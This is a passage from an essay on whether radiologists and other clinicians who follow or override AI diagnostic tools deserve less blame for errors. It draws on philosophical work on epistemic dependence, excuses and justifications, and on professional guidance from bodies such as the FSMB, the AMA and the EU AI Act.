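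Bjerring and Busch think that doctors will have an obligation to follow superior systems, but that doing so will fail patients in another way, because a doctor cannot share and discuss reasons she does not have. They allow that a practitioner might be "excused" from following a system if she has practical know-how that nobody can encode in it. Pozzi and colleagues object that this wording assumes that a clinician's trained eye is inferior. "Excused" is also the wrong word because a doctor who departs from a recommendation when she knows something the system lacks, or when her patient weighs the risks differently, has done the right thing on the evidence. She is justified and needs no excuse.

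## Whether sound deference lowers blame

If the last of the four premises accounts for how bad a miss is, together they can establish that a radiologist should follow the tool. Concluding that she deserves less blame when the patient turns out to have a bleed requires two further claims. The first is that blame depends on how good her decision was given what she knew and should have known, regardless of what the scan turned out to show. The second is that she made that good decision herself.

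People who believe in moral luck reject the first claim because they think a bad result can add to a person's blame even when it was beyond her control. But both versions that end badly have the same result, so on their view the result would add as much blame to the radiologist who overrode the tool as to the one who followed it.

A professional can reach the conclusion that sound deference would have produced without deferring soundly. Suppose two radiologists, on different nights, each see what looks like blood on a scan, but the tool shows "no bleed" and they report no bleed. The first remembers that the hospital tested the tool on several thousand of its own scans and that it seldom missed a bleed of this size. She looks again and decides that the tool is more likely to be right than she is and that the remaining risk is small enough. The second accepts the tool's result because it lets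 her close the case and go home. The tests support both reports, but only the first radiologist relied on them, so only she has a justification. The second could look up the tests the next morning and quote them accurately to the family, but they were not her reason for clearing the patient.

### What a justification and an excuse each imply

Even if the first radiologist's patient did have a bleed, following the tool may have been the right decision on the evidence. In that case, she should make the same decision about similar scans in the future, and the hospital should want her to. She will regret the injury, but she was not at fault. A more careful radiologist would have written the same report, so if the hospital wants fewer such injuries, it has to improve the tool or pay for second readings.

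An excuse has different consequences from a justification. A radiologist who overlooked a blurred scan at the end of a double shift ought to act differently next time, and she can reasonably apologise for her decision as well as for the injury. The hospital also has to change its shifts. Excuses come in degrees, so she would be excused more after twenty hours on duty than after nine.

The careful radiologist is not to blame for missing a bleed, whether her report counts as right or as wrong but excused because she did not know. Someone who calls it wrong is using "right" to mean whatever would have been best given all the facts, including those nobody could see. But if every reasonable miss counts as wrong but excused, she ends up in the same category as her exhausted colleague, although only the colleague needs to do anything differently.

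A justification also removes less blame than it may seem to. The colleague who has no tool and honestly misreads the scan deserves little or no blame if she took ordinary care, so a tool could hardly lower it. The radiologist who followed the tool saw the bleed, and setting aside what she saw would be a serious fault without a good reason. The tool's record can supply that reason, so sound deference reduces her blame to about the colleague's level, but not below it.

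### The argument from epistemic enslavement

All of this requires the professional to have decided well, but in 1998 the philosopher of technology Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a defence that does not. He argued that users of some computer systems are not responsible for the disasters they help to cause, because they are in no position to decide for themselves. His *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* describes the worry behind this argument, that computers may stretch their users until "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". Such users get better answers than they could find alone, but they can no longer think for themselves about the right thing to do and account to others on that basis, as we traditionally ask of a moral person.

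Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, reconstructs the argument in order to criticise it. It begins with epistemic dependence, which the philosopher John Hardwig described in a 1985 paper. A person is epistemically dependent on an expert when she has good reason to believe that the expert has good reason for a claim, but cannot assess the claim herself. Hardwig's example is his dependence on physicists for the truth of Einstein's theory of relativity. Van den Hoven extends the idea to expert information systems, which are computers that store or generate information for decision-makers. On this view, the user cannot tell whether the output is true but has good reason to think that the system can determine this, so she cannot rationally refuse to defer to it.

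He then describes a kind of workplace that he calls an epistemic niche, in which outside circumstances prevent people from evaluating the claims they work with. Four conditions are together enough to make one:

- **Inscrutability.** Nobody can monitor everything the computers in the system are doing, or keep track of it all.
- **Pressure.** Users must make some decisions in very little time, cannot avoid making them, and cannot bring in expertise from outside.
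- **Error.** The computers may contain programming mistakes, a faulty model of the world, or faults that testing cannot find, and connecting several systems may produce behaviour that nobody predicted.
- **Opacity.** Because of the other three conditions, users cannot question the system in the way people question a human expert to find out whether he is reliable.

Van den Hoven calls a user "epistemically enslaved" to a system when she is epistemically dependent on it and "narrowly embedded" in a niche that contains it. He argues that such a user lacks intellectual autonomy because she does not know the grounds for the claims she accepts. Without intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others, and both abilities are part of moral autonomy. He concludes that we cannot hold her morally responsible for a disaster, even when she is one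 of its causes. He also thinks she cannot help believing the output, since people do not freely choose their beliefs and her training has taught her to take the system's picture of the world as accurate.

He still leaves users with some responsibility, because he thinks they also have a "meta-task responsibility" to ensure that their working conditions let them do their jobs without causing harm. Enslavement is therefore at most a partial excuse.

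The argument applies poorly to the radiologist, who can read the scan herself and can usually phone a colleague. A pilot who has seconds to obey an alert about an aircraft he cannot see is much closer to van den Hoven's user. So is an emergency doctor who was never trained to read head scans and relies on the tool when no radiologist is on duty. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not excuse someone who saw a bleed and set her own reading aside.

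### Rooksby's replies

Rooksby first objects that enslavement, as van den Hoven defines it, is everywhere. Whenever we assume that a building will not fall down, we rely on experts whose claims we cannot check and whose mistakes we cannot detect. By his definitions, she could call herself enslaved to her mechanic, to the makers of her power tools and even to her own glasses. Only the pressure condition goes beyond ordinary dependence, and people often have to act quickly too. If the argument were correct, we would all be responsible for far less than we assume. She also does not think it matters much that the expert is a machine, because when equipment without a computer fails, we may also be unable to trace the harm to its designer or builder.

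Van den Hoven could answer that the excuse depends on the pressure condition. A driver can ask another garage about her brakes on any free afternoon, while the pilot cannot ask anybody. Rooksby's complaint shows that dependence alone excuses nobody, which matters for hospitals, where people sometimes speak as if the software's opacity were a sufficient excuse. The complaint leaves open whether dependence under severe pressure excuses anyone.

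Her other reply, which she considers more substantial, is that users are not compelled to believe what a system tells them, any more than a driver is compelled to believe the petrol gauge. She explains what they do instead using the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. To believe something is to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to decide to use it as a premise in one's reasoning, whether or not one feels that it is true. Suppose an air traffic controller sees a plane heading towards a runway that the computer lists as clear. The controller may believe that the runway is not clear and still accept that it is, and act accordingly, because the system is generally far more reliable than she is.

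It is strange to call deference rational in this example. A plane in plain view is about as good a reason to depart from the system as Professor Glotz's broken leg is to ignore the table about his Fridays, even though the system is generally reliable. But Rooksby needs only the weaker claim that the controller had a choice, and she leaves aside when people should trust their own judgement over an expert's.

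Her distinction fits the radiologist who defers against her own reading. She may still believe that there is blood on the scan while accepting, for the purposes of the report, that there is none. She has made a decision, and according to Rooksby she can defend it as rational in the circumstances, but not by claiming that she was compelled to defer.

The two defences differ in what a person has to prove. Van den Hoven's is that the software compelled her, so its quality is irrelevant. Rooksby's is that deferring was rational, so she has to show that she had good grounds for trusting this tool with this scan. Because Rooksby's defence is a justification, it is harder to establish, but anyone who establishes it has shown that she acted well.

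Rooksby also argues that users can be answerable for what they do even if they could not help believing the system. She takes up van den Hoven's example of French police officers who shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed the car as stolen. The computer gave them information but did not recommend a course of action, and Rooksby assumes that they could have done something less deadly. She applies a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo, under which ignorance excuses an act only if the person could not have avoided the act, given the ignorance, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. Even if the officers had no way to know that the record was false, and so were not responsible for believing it, they are answerable for the shooting because they could have avoided it while believing that the car was stolen.

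A radiologist who accepts the tool's finding that there is no bleed also keeps some discretion. She can still ask for a second reading, or advise the ward to keep the patient overnight and repeat the scan. Rooksby accepts that discretion runs out when a system issues orders and leaves no reasonable alternative, and she does not deny that some users bear no responsibility at all. She also limits her claim to answerability, and says that whether such users are to blame is a further question.

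### When a clinician has to comply

Van den Hoven's later work relies less on the idea that users cannot help what they believe. In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) apply the notion of a niche to life-critical care. They think dependence becomes harmful when a clinician cannot critically assess an output on the spot and is therefore morally obliged to comply with it. Not complying would mean taking a moral risk that she could not justify at the time.

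On this account a clinician who complies is doing what she ought to do, so it is hard to see how she could be to blame. Her defence is therefore a justification, much like the one Rooksby offers. But the three draw a gloomier conclusion, that a professional who must comply with something she cannot question has lost part of what made her a professional, even if every patient benefits. They think suitable design of the niche can address the problem, which leaves the work to the people who choose the software and arrange the workplace.

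A clinician is obliged to follow the tool only if she has no reason to doubt its output. If she knows that the patient received contrast dye an hour ago, she can justify going against the tool at the time, so she has no duty to comply. Nobody has a duty to follow a tool with a poor record, since ignoring it carries little risk.

### From believing a diagnosis to acting on it

The police case also illustrates a more general difference between being justified in believing something and being justified in acting on it. The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma have argued that opaque algorithms can justify a doctor's beliefs, but they note that this alone would not make her decisions ethical. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue that an algorithm's diagnosis may justify a clinician in believing that a patient has cancer, but that further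 moral considerations have to support giving chemotherapy. They add that in medicine it is not always easy to tell moral considerations from those that bear on belief.

Defending the radiologist's belief covers only part of what she did. Suppose she weighed the tool's all-clear against her own reading and was right to think there was a 95% chance of no bleed. She could have written just "no bleed", or she could have written that the scan was probably clear, that one area looked suspicious to her, and that the ward should repeat the scan if the headache got worse. Both reports follow the tool. But if she wrote only "no bleed" and the patient deteriorates at home without having been told what to watch for, his family can accept what she says about the tool's accuracy and still blame her for the wording.

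The gap matters more with treatment. An emergency surgeon who accepts the tool's message that there is a bleed has a reason to prepare the operating theatre. But whether to open the skull of a frail 88-year-old is a separate decision, and the tool's accuracy is only one of the numbers that go into it. The surgeon can't defend that decision by saying that she deferred to a better judge, because the tool did not assess whether to operate.

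### Ignorance she could have avoided

A radiologist can be to blame for a decision that was sound given what she knew if she should have known more, as the man who threw away the treadmill's booklet unread should have. *Artificial intelligence in health care* makes a similar exception for lack of control, which is no excuse if the person lost control through recklessness.

Mishra describes a doctor who cannot cure a patient because he paid no attention when his medical school taught the treatment. Philosophers call the earlier failure the "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant, and the later mistake the "unwitting act".

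Suppose the tool had done badly in tests on patients with earlier brain surgery, whose scans look unusual. The hospital held a short training session on the tool's limits, but the radiologist skipped it. Months later she sees what looks like blood on such a patient's scan, the tool shows "no bleed", and she follows it. She reasons correctly for a tool that is right on 95% of scans and concludes that the chance of a bleed is about 5%. But on patients like this one, the tool is right only 80% of the time. If she is still right 90% of the time, and bleeds are as common among these patients as among others, the chance was 20%. Her reasoning was sound, but she used the wrong accuracy figure for the tool because she had skipped the session.

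Whether that makes her blameworthy depends on how far back a fault must go, which is disputed. On Zimmerman's view, she is to blame only if she knowingly did wrong at some point, for example by skipping the session. Mishra sets out two less forgiving views. William FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is blameworthy if it comes from vices such as laziness, arrogance or overconfidence, even if the person did not notice having them. Others ask whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A radiologist whose hospital had invited her to hear about the tool's limits could have foreseen that it would fail on some patients, and that she would not know which ones.

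The radiologist has a much better excuse if the hospital never held the session. According to Mishra, to use such a tool rationally, a doctor needs to know its recommendation and any explanation it gives, how accurate it is in this kind of case, what the explanation adds to that, how she compares with the tool, and how much weight to give its verdict in light of that comparison. He points out that she cannot avoid taking a stance on all of these, because a doctor who simply finds the output unconvincing has in effect assumed that her own judgement is worth more. But most doctors have had no training in some of these matters, and Mishra thinks this makes their ignorance less blameworthy than ignorance of something purely medical. Blame for a bad decision about a tool can therefore be slight when the hospital expected its radiologists to work out the statistics for themselves.

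Professionals who override a tool can be culpably ignorant, just as those who follow one can. Mishra's example is a doctor who disagrees with a system about as accurate as he is. He assumes without thinking that one should stand by one's own analysis in such cases, and a patient comes to harm. Some philosophers who specialise in disagreement defend that principle, and others reject it. Mishra compares the doctor to a bystander who slaps a choking stranger on the back and makes things worse. Some medical experts might have done the same, but the bystander had no expert grounds for it, so their agreement does not excuse him.

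Mishra then finds the comparison imperfect. Philosophers who defend standing firm do so partly because it seems intuitively right. The doctor stood firm for that reason too, so it is unclear that he was worse informed than they were. This is a real difficulty when the doctor and the system are equally good. It mostly disappears when the system has the better record, because a doctor can then check the results of the times he stood firm, and an intuition about self-trust doesn't make up for bad results.

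### One standard for following and overriding

If blame depends on the quality of a decision, the same standard must apply to following a tool and to overriding it. A radiologist who does either can be justified, excused, or blameworthy for failing to find something out.

Suppose a radiologist has good grounds for overriding the tool but turns out to be wrong. The tool flags a bleed and she sees none, which on the earlier figures leaves a 19% chance of a bleed. She then finds in the notes that the patient received contrast dye before the scan. If, among disputed alarms like this one, such dye is ten times as common when the alarm is false as when it is real, the chance of a bleed falls to about 2%. She reports no bleed, but the patient has one. A colleague who followed the tool's all-clear against her own reading accepted a 5% chance of a bleed, and her patient had one too. If the colleague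 had a good enough reason, so did the radiologist, who took the smaller risk. The radiologist's record shows that she went against a correct warning, but this does not count against her, because the colleague also did so when she went against her own reading.

If the notes had contained nothing and she had overridden the alarm only because she felt sure, she would deserve more blame than the colleague, because she would have taken nearly four times the risk without a reason.

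The standard also applies to decisions that turn out well. If the radiologist accepted the tool's message so that she could go home, and the patient happened to have no bleed, she cannot be blamed for an injury. She still read the scan badly, and a head of department who saw her do it would be right to object. Because the tool is good, she might do this for a year without harming anyone, but she would still have been careless each time.

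Bjerring and Busch place the burden of justification on the clinician who overrides a superior system, as Pozzi and colleagues point out in their paper on disagreement between clinicians and AI. Some inequality is fair if the system really is superior, because a radiologist who follows it can cite its record, while one who overrides it has to cite something about the case, such as the dye. But the inequality comes from the system's record, not from overriding as such. The Siemens Healthineers prototype was wrong more often than the radiologists at the German hospital, so a radiologist who abandoned her own reading in favor of the prototype's would be the one who had to justify herself.

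Pozzi and colleagues criticise guidelines that require a human to be able to overrule an AI system but don't say when that would be appropriate. They also criticise the assumption that human intervention will generally improve matters. Their counterexample comes from outside medicine. In 2015, the Smiler rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers crashed after a human overruled a computerised safety system, and five people were seriously injured. Judging that person by the same standard as a radiologist would mean asking what grounds there were for thinking the system was wrong, and how easily someone could have checked the track. Pozzi and colleagues also note that researchers have paid little attention to patients harmed because a clinician overruled a correct AI system, whereas there is plenty of writing about malpractice when AI displaces clinicians. Anyone who judges by the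 published cases may therefore come to think that following an AI system is riskier than overruling it.

### What this implies for the gap in felt responsibility

Professionals who follow a tool have no reason to feel less answerable than those who override one, since both must explain a decision they made. Those who follow it are justified in feeling less to blame when following was the better decision, and how often that is true depends on the tool.

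The example of the 1,000 scans can show how much. The radiologist is right on 90% of scans throughout, and 10% of the patients have a bleed. The table gives the chance that a patient she sends home after disagreeing with the algorithm has a bleed, if she knows nothing else about the case.

| Accuracy of the tool | She overrode its alarm | She followed its all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 5% |
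| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% |

With the best of these tools, the radiologist who overrode took almost four times the risk of the one who followed, so it is fair for her to feel worse. With the worst, the radiologist who followed took about four times the risk, and she ought to feel more to blame than the one who overrode if she knew or should have known how poor the tool was. When the tool and the radiologist are equally accurate, following and overriding carry the same risk, so neither radiologist has reason to feel worse than the other. This may be common, because Alexopoulos and colleagues judged tools that detect bleeds to be equivalent to experienced clinicians.

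The table also assumes that she read the scan. A radiologist who has stopped looking closely because she relies on the tool may feel very little responsibility for a miss, since she took almost no part in the decision. A colleague who studied the scan, saw blood and decided on good evidence to trust the tool may feel much worse, although only she has a justification.

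## The case for full professional responsibility

The opposing view is that the radiologist is equally responsible however good the tool is. She signed the report, so she is fully responsible for a missed bleed whether she followed the tool, overrode it or never had one. Defenders can appeal to the role she accepted, the need for someone who can give reasons, the fact that a tool cannot bear blame, and the incentives a more lenient rule would create. These considerations support holding her fully answerable, but they are not enough to show that she is fully to blame.

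### What she took on

A patient with a headache did not choose the software his doctor uses and cannot test it. He relies on the doctor, who trained for years and freely accepted a position in which the hospital trusts her to sign reports. If she were less responsible for a report whenever software had made a suggestion, he could not know how far to rely on her signature.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, set out a version of this argument in order to answer it. On this argument, colleagues and computers may contribute to a decision, but the clinician in charge gathers and weighs the information and decides. Part of her job is to catch errors in the advice she gets, so she is responsible if she misses one.

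The role explains why she cannot send the family to the software company for an explanation. But a radiologist undertakes to read scans with proper skill and care, not to find every bleed. The colleague who had no tool and honestly misread the scan used proper skill and care, and is not to blame despite having accepted the same role. Accepting the role therefore cannot be enough to make a radiologist blameworthy for a miss. Anyone who blames her has to show that she fell below the standard the role sets.

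A defender of full responsibility might reply that the patient was relying on the radiologist's own judgement, which she set aside. The patient might forgive an honest misreading but not a doctor who saw blood and reported none. Yet patients also rely on doctors to recognise when someone else knows better, and a radiologist who changes her mind after phoning a more experienced colleague has not let anyone down. The patient has a stronger complaint if nobody told him that software was involved. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors, recommends telling patients when and how doctors use AI in their care.

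Smith and colleagues reply that the argument assumes the clinician can spot the errors. She can ask a human adviser how he reached his opinion, and he has the same information as she does. She cannot question an opaque system in this way, and the hospital bought it because it finds things she would miss. This is a good reply for errors that only a better reader of scans would notice. It does not cover errors that the patient's notes reveal, such as a false alarm caused by contrast dye, and her role requires her to catch those.

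### Someone to give reasons, and someone to blame

The patient's family needs a person who can explain why the hospital sent him home, listen to their objections and act differently next time. The developer's engineers can explain how the tool performed on thousands of scans, but not why this man went home that night. A defendant denied bail similarly needs a judge who can give reasons and respond when his lawyer disputes them, which a risk score cannot do.

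The FSMB says a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and that acting without one may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why and be prepared to defend the choice if the patient does badly.

This is a strong argument for full answerability, but it counts against full blame. There would be little point in the family asking the radiologist for her reasons if a careful radiologist were blamed as much as one who wanted to go home.

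Reasons are harder to give when a tool is opaque. The FSMB does not want to ban opaque tools, but it expects a physician to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output and a reason why following it met the standard of care. The radiologist can give the reason by citing the tool's record. An interpretation is harder to give, because a "no bleed" message may not point to anything on the image, and she might be tempted to make something up. Bleher and Braun report Alex London's view that evidence of a system's reliability should take precedence over explanations of how it works. He argues that doctors' own decisions are no more explainable, since they draw on experience, associations and causal evidence. If he is right, an accurate account of the tool's record is a better reason than a guess about how it works.

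The tool cannot take any blame, but it does not follow that the radiologist must take all of it. The worry is that if she deserved less, the rest would disappear, and a man could suffer brain damage without anyone being fully to blame. Writers on AI call this a "responsibility gap". This worry assumes that every injury comes with a fixed amount of blame that someone must bear. If a bleed is too faint for anyone to see, the patient suffers just as much and nobody is to blame. If someone is at fault, it may be the hospital, for installing software that nobody had tested on its patients.

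Bleher and Braun borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Tigard that seems to help the argument. We hold people responsible for damage done by their pets, even when they had no direct control over the animal and could not have foreseen the harm. If a dog tears a neighbour's curtains, its owner should apologise and pay for new ones. But we would blame her only if she had done something wrong, such as leaving the gate open. The example therefore supports answerability and liability without fault, but not blame.

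### The motive to follow

If a hospital announced that anyone who follows the tool bears less responsibility, following it would be the safer choice for the radiologist, even when overriding it was better for the patient. In the example of the 1,000 scans, she would have a reason to always follow the tool, although overriding it on the blurred scans where she disagreed with it would prevent eight errors.

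Following an algorithm should not in itself reduce a clinician's blame for an error. Blaming her for every error would remove the motive to follow the algorithm just to avoid blame, since she would then do best by making as few errors as possible. But the same rule would blame a colleague who works without a tool and honestly misreads 100 of every 1,000 scans. Smith and colleagues add that clinicians who had to bear all the responsibility for an opaque system's errors would be justified in refusing to use it, and patients would then lose its benefits.

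A rule that lowers blame only for people with good grounds for following a tool also removes the motive to follow it just to avoid blame, because the rule does not protect a radiologist who ignores a relevant blur on a scan. But the rule is hard to apply, because a radiologist who weighed the test results and one who wanted to go home can tell the family the same story. If the hospital cannot tell them apart, the rule protects both, and following the tool becomes a way to avoid blame after all. This is a good reason for institutions to be strict about evidence, but it does not show that the careful radiologist deserves blame.

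The FSMB wants physicians to document how they used any result the tool produced. A note saying that the physician looked again at a suspicious area, and explaining why she trusted the tool about it, is more convincing if she writes it that night than a month later. However, the FSMB specifically asks physicians to document their reasons only when they depart from the recommendation. Physicians therefore have less paperwork when they follow it, which gives them a small incentive to do so.

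### What professional and public bodies require

The Comité de Bioética de España's joint opinion *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) treats responsibility as a moral duty and liability as a legal obligation. Some official statements about AI in medicine do not distinguish the two.

The UK's General Medical Council, which registers and disciplines doctors, expects them to be "responsible for the decisions they take" when using AI. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, it also expects developers, employers or doctors who created, tested or updated a technology to remain responsible for that work once the technology is in use. The document does not mention blame or liability. The Medical Council of New Zealand, in *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, likewise holds doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions, and asks them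 to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, also tells its members that they are responsible for their decisions.

The FSMB comes closest to assigning full blame. It describes the physician as "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and wants her held accountable for "any harms that occur". Taken literally, this includes harms that nobody could have prevented. But the FSMB also makes the extent of accountability depend on the tool and its risks, with more scrutiny for tools whose functions come closer to practising medicine. Its request for a rationale also wouldn't make sense if a good one gave the physician no protection. The FSMB most likely means that she must answer for any harm, and that a board may discipline her if her answer is inadequate.

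Another reason the FSMB focuses on the physician is that its members, the state boards, can discipline a doctor but not a software company. The FSMB nevertheless recommends that hospitals and others who select tools give physicians training and reports on each tool's performance. It announced a review of its policy in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), with particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. It is hard to say what "ultimately responsible" would mean for a doctor who never saw the case.

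The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, adopted a policy in November 2024 that doctors should not be liable for a technology's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. The AMA also wants developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to accept liability for misdiagnoses. If an organisation makes a tool mandatory in a way that prevents doctors from reducing the risk, the AMA wants that organisation to take all the liability. The background discussion in *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, where these positions appear, still describes physicians as ultimately responsible for selecting and using devices appropriately. It also warns that claiming not to understand a system will probably weaken a doctor's defence.

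The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, and it also wants to keep them in charge. In June 2026, it adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors rather than decide by itself. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AMA policy would have such tools used at the treating physician's direction. A critic could object that doctors want authority without liability, but a radiologist controls whether to accept a tool's message and not how well the company built it, so she can reasonably answer for her decision while the company pays for the tool's defects.

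Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution for an AMA meeting, reprints an older policy that doctors should not be penalised for declining to use AI while standards of care are unsettled. This would protect doctors whether or not they favour AI, but it doesn't address whether a doctor who used a tool was right to reject its advice.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) principle of responsibility and accountability does not single out clinicians. In the WHO's wording, as reproduced by ICTworks, "stakeholders" must ensure that a system can perform its tasks and that properly trained people use it under appropriate conditions. The WHO also proposes a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help evaluate the technology during development and deployment. ITU (2022), a publication of the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the same principle among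 six. In December 2025 the WHO was still urging governments to clarify who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, according to the Global Government Forum's *World Health Organization urges governments to clarify liability for AI in healthcare* (2025). The question is also open in the UK, where the Professional Standards Authority, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), asks who would be ethically and legally responsible if a bad recommendation harmed someone, and finds only limited guidance for health and social care staff.

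The European Union's AI Act divides oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk between the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. These systems include some that triage emergency patients and some that assist judges. Article 14 requires suppliers to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for any tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

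Neither article sets out who is to blame for a bad outcome or who should compensate a patient, and neither requires the overseer to catch every error. They place duties on the supplier and the organisation. A hospital that named a radiologist as overseer but allowed no time to look at the scans would not have met its own duties. These duties do not bind anyone yet, because the amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Comité de Bioética de España warns that laws meant to protect patients, including this one, may leave gaps in enforcement and liability.

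### Crumple zones and superhuman judgement

Smith and colleagues object that a company can influence a clinical decision while the clinician alone bears responsibility for it. They quote an unnamed IBM consultant who insisted that Watson, a system that ranked cancer treatments for each patient, only made recommendations. Yet developers promote such systems for abilities that clinicians lack. If a patient is harmed, the developer can say that the doctor made the decision.

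The doctor is then what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and the doctor protects the company by taking the blame. A similar term, "liability sink", compares the doctor to a heat sink, which draws heat away from a computer chip. Both terms describe someone who is held more responsible than her part in the events warrants, so they apply only if others deserve some of the responsibility. They do not fit a radiologist who ignored the dye in the notes, even if the company would be happy to see her take the blame.

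One reply is that it hardly matters who is responsible as long as the patient is compensated, and that the doctor's employer usually pays. Smith and colleagues answer that a lawsuit harms a doctor professionally and personally even when someone else pays. They add that a developer who never pays has no incentive to make a system better than profit requires. Incentives are therefore also a reason against holding radiologists solely responsible, since a rule meant to keep them careful might make developers careless.

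Smith and colleagues describe a further injustice as a "no-win dilemma". The clinician hears that the system makes mistakes and that she should check it, but also that it sees things she cannot. She is at fault if she follows a wrong output or rejects a correct one, and she cannot tell which outputs are wrong. This is a dilemma only if fault depends on the result. If fault depends on the evidence she had, a clinician who knows the system's record can act well even when she follows a wrong output or rejects a correct one. She is still trapped if nobody has told her the record, or if her employer judges her by results alone.

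Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers made a related complaint in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, they argue that organisations expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors and also to know when to override it. Doctors can rely on bad advice or reject good advice, and avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely. Myers calls the burden "almost superhuman".

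In the example of the 1,000 scans, a radiologist who never followed the tool when it was wrong and never overrode it when it was right would make only five errors, whereas even the rule with the fewest errors left 19. Blaming a radiologist whenever she picked the wrong side of a disagreement would hold her to a standard that no available method can meet.

This is a good argument against blaming her according to results, but she can still reasonably be expected to use her judgement, read the notes and know roughly how reliable the tool is. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want organisations to help by introducing checklists, tracking how patients fare after doctors use AI, and giving doctors practice in simulations. The hospital should do the tracking because a radiologist may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home, so she can't work out from memory how often she was right to disagree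 with the tool.

### Whether sharing reduces her part

Smith and colleagues think developers meet the ordinary conditions for being responsible for the harm their systems cause. A company can choose not to sell its system, and it can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that busy clinicians will sometimes act on its errors, even if it cannot predict which ones. Warning users to be careful is not enough, since the company knows that users are fallible. It should have considered the likely harms and taken steps to prevent them, just as a clinician should.

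They state that this "does not relieve the clinician" of her own responsibility. But they also argue that it is unfair for her to bear all of it, which suggests that the developer's share would reduce hers. Whether it does depends on what the clinician and the developer are sharing.

Compensation is a fixed sum, so if a court awards a patient €500,000 and the developer pays €300,000, the hospital or its insurer owes the remaining €200,000. Smith's doctoral thesis, *Artificial intelligence use in clinical decision-making* (2022), proposes "risk pooling", which would provide for harmed patients and let developers accept responsibility in advance. Such a scheme could reduce what doctors and hospitals stand to lose, regardless of how much blame each party deserved.

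A professional is no less to blame because an algorithm's developer is also to blame. Smith and colleagues use the example of a system that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma had done unusually well in the data because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, so the system learned that asthma lowered the risk. Its developers noticed the error, and nobody used the system on patients. If a company had sold it without noticing the error, and a doctor who knew the danger of asthma had sent such a patient home on its advice, each would have made a serious mistake. The company's carelessness would have added to the total blame without reducing the doctor's.

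Someone else's conduct can still reduce the radiologist's blame by changing what she knew or what she could do. Suppose again that the tool does badly on patients who have had brain surgery, but that neither she nor the hospital has any way of finding out. She follows it on such a patient, and he is harmed. Nobody is to blame if the developer tested the tool properly and the weakness was undetectable, but the developer is to blame if it knew about the weakness and concealed it. In both cases she is justified because she had good evidence and no way to know better, so her justification does not depend on the developer's guilt.

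A hospital can also reduce a doctor's blame by limiting her control. Smith and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys a system that a national body has approved, insurers expect doctors to use, and the patient asks for. Those pressures make it harder for the doctor to refuse the system, but she is still free to reject a particular output. A rule that every report must match the tool's message would remove that freedom. She could still object or raise the alarm, but the hospital would have made the decision she was signing, and the people who wrote the rule would deserve most of the blame for a foreseeable miss.

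Bleher and Braun discuss a clinician who firmly disagrees with a system but follows it because it has always been right before. They ask whether it is fair to hold only her accountable if the patient is harmed. They think moral responsibility may accumulate or shift when more people are involved, depending on how the hospital builds the system into its work. In another of their cases, everyone uses a system properly, but it gives some groups of patients worse recommendations because its training data were biased. The clinician may then be blameless, and the people to question are those who chose the data and those who approved the system for those patients.

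Defenders of full professional responsibility can still object that sharing responsibility makes people careless. Bleher and Braun borrow the term "diffusion of responsibility" from social psychologists, who use it to explain why bystanders may fail to help in an emergency when others are present. If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer share responsibility for a missed finding, each may assume that another is checking. The remedy is to make each answerable for something specific. The developer would answer for how it tested the tool and what it disclosed, and the hospital for choosing the tool, training the staff and monitoring the results. The radiologist would answer for her whole report, including her decision to rely on the tool.

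## What the duty to verify requires

A radiologist who is responsible for her decision to rely on a tool needs good reason to rely on it, and someone has to establish that reason by checking. Guidance for doctors rarely specifies what to check. For example, the Medical Council of New Zealand asks doctors to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient, which combines at least two questions. "Verify the AI" can refer to three separate jobs, and a person who can do one of them may be unable to do another.

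| What to check | The question | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Does it do this job well enough in this hospital? | The developer and the hospital | Before anyone uses it, and again after updates |
| The fit | Is this patient like the ones on whom someone tested it? | The radiologist, if she knows the tool's limits | In every case |
| The output | Is this message right? | The radiologist or another reader | Before she signs the report |

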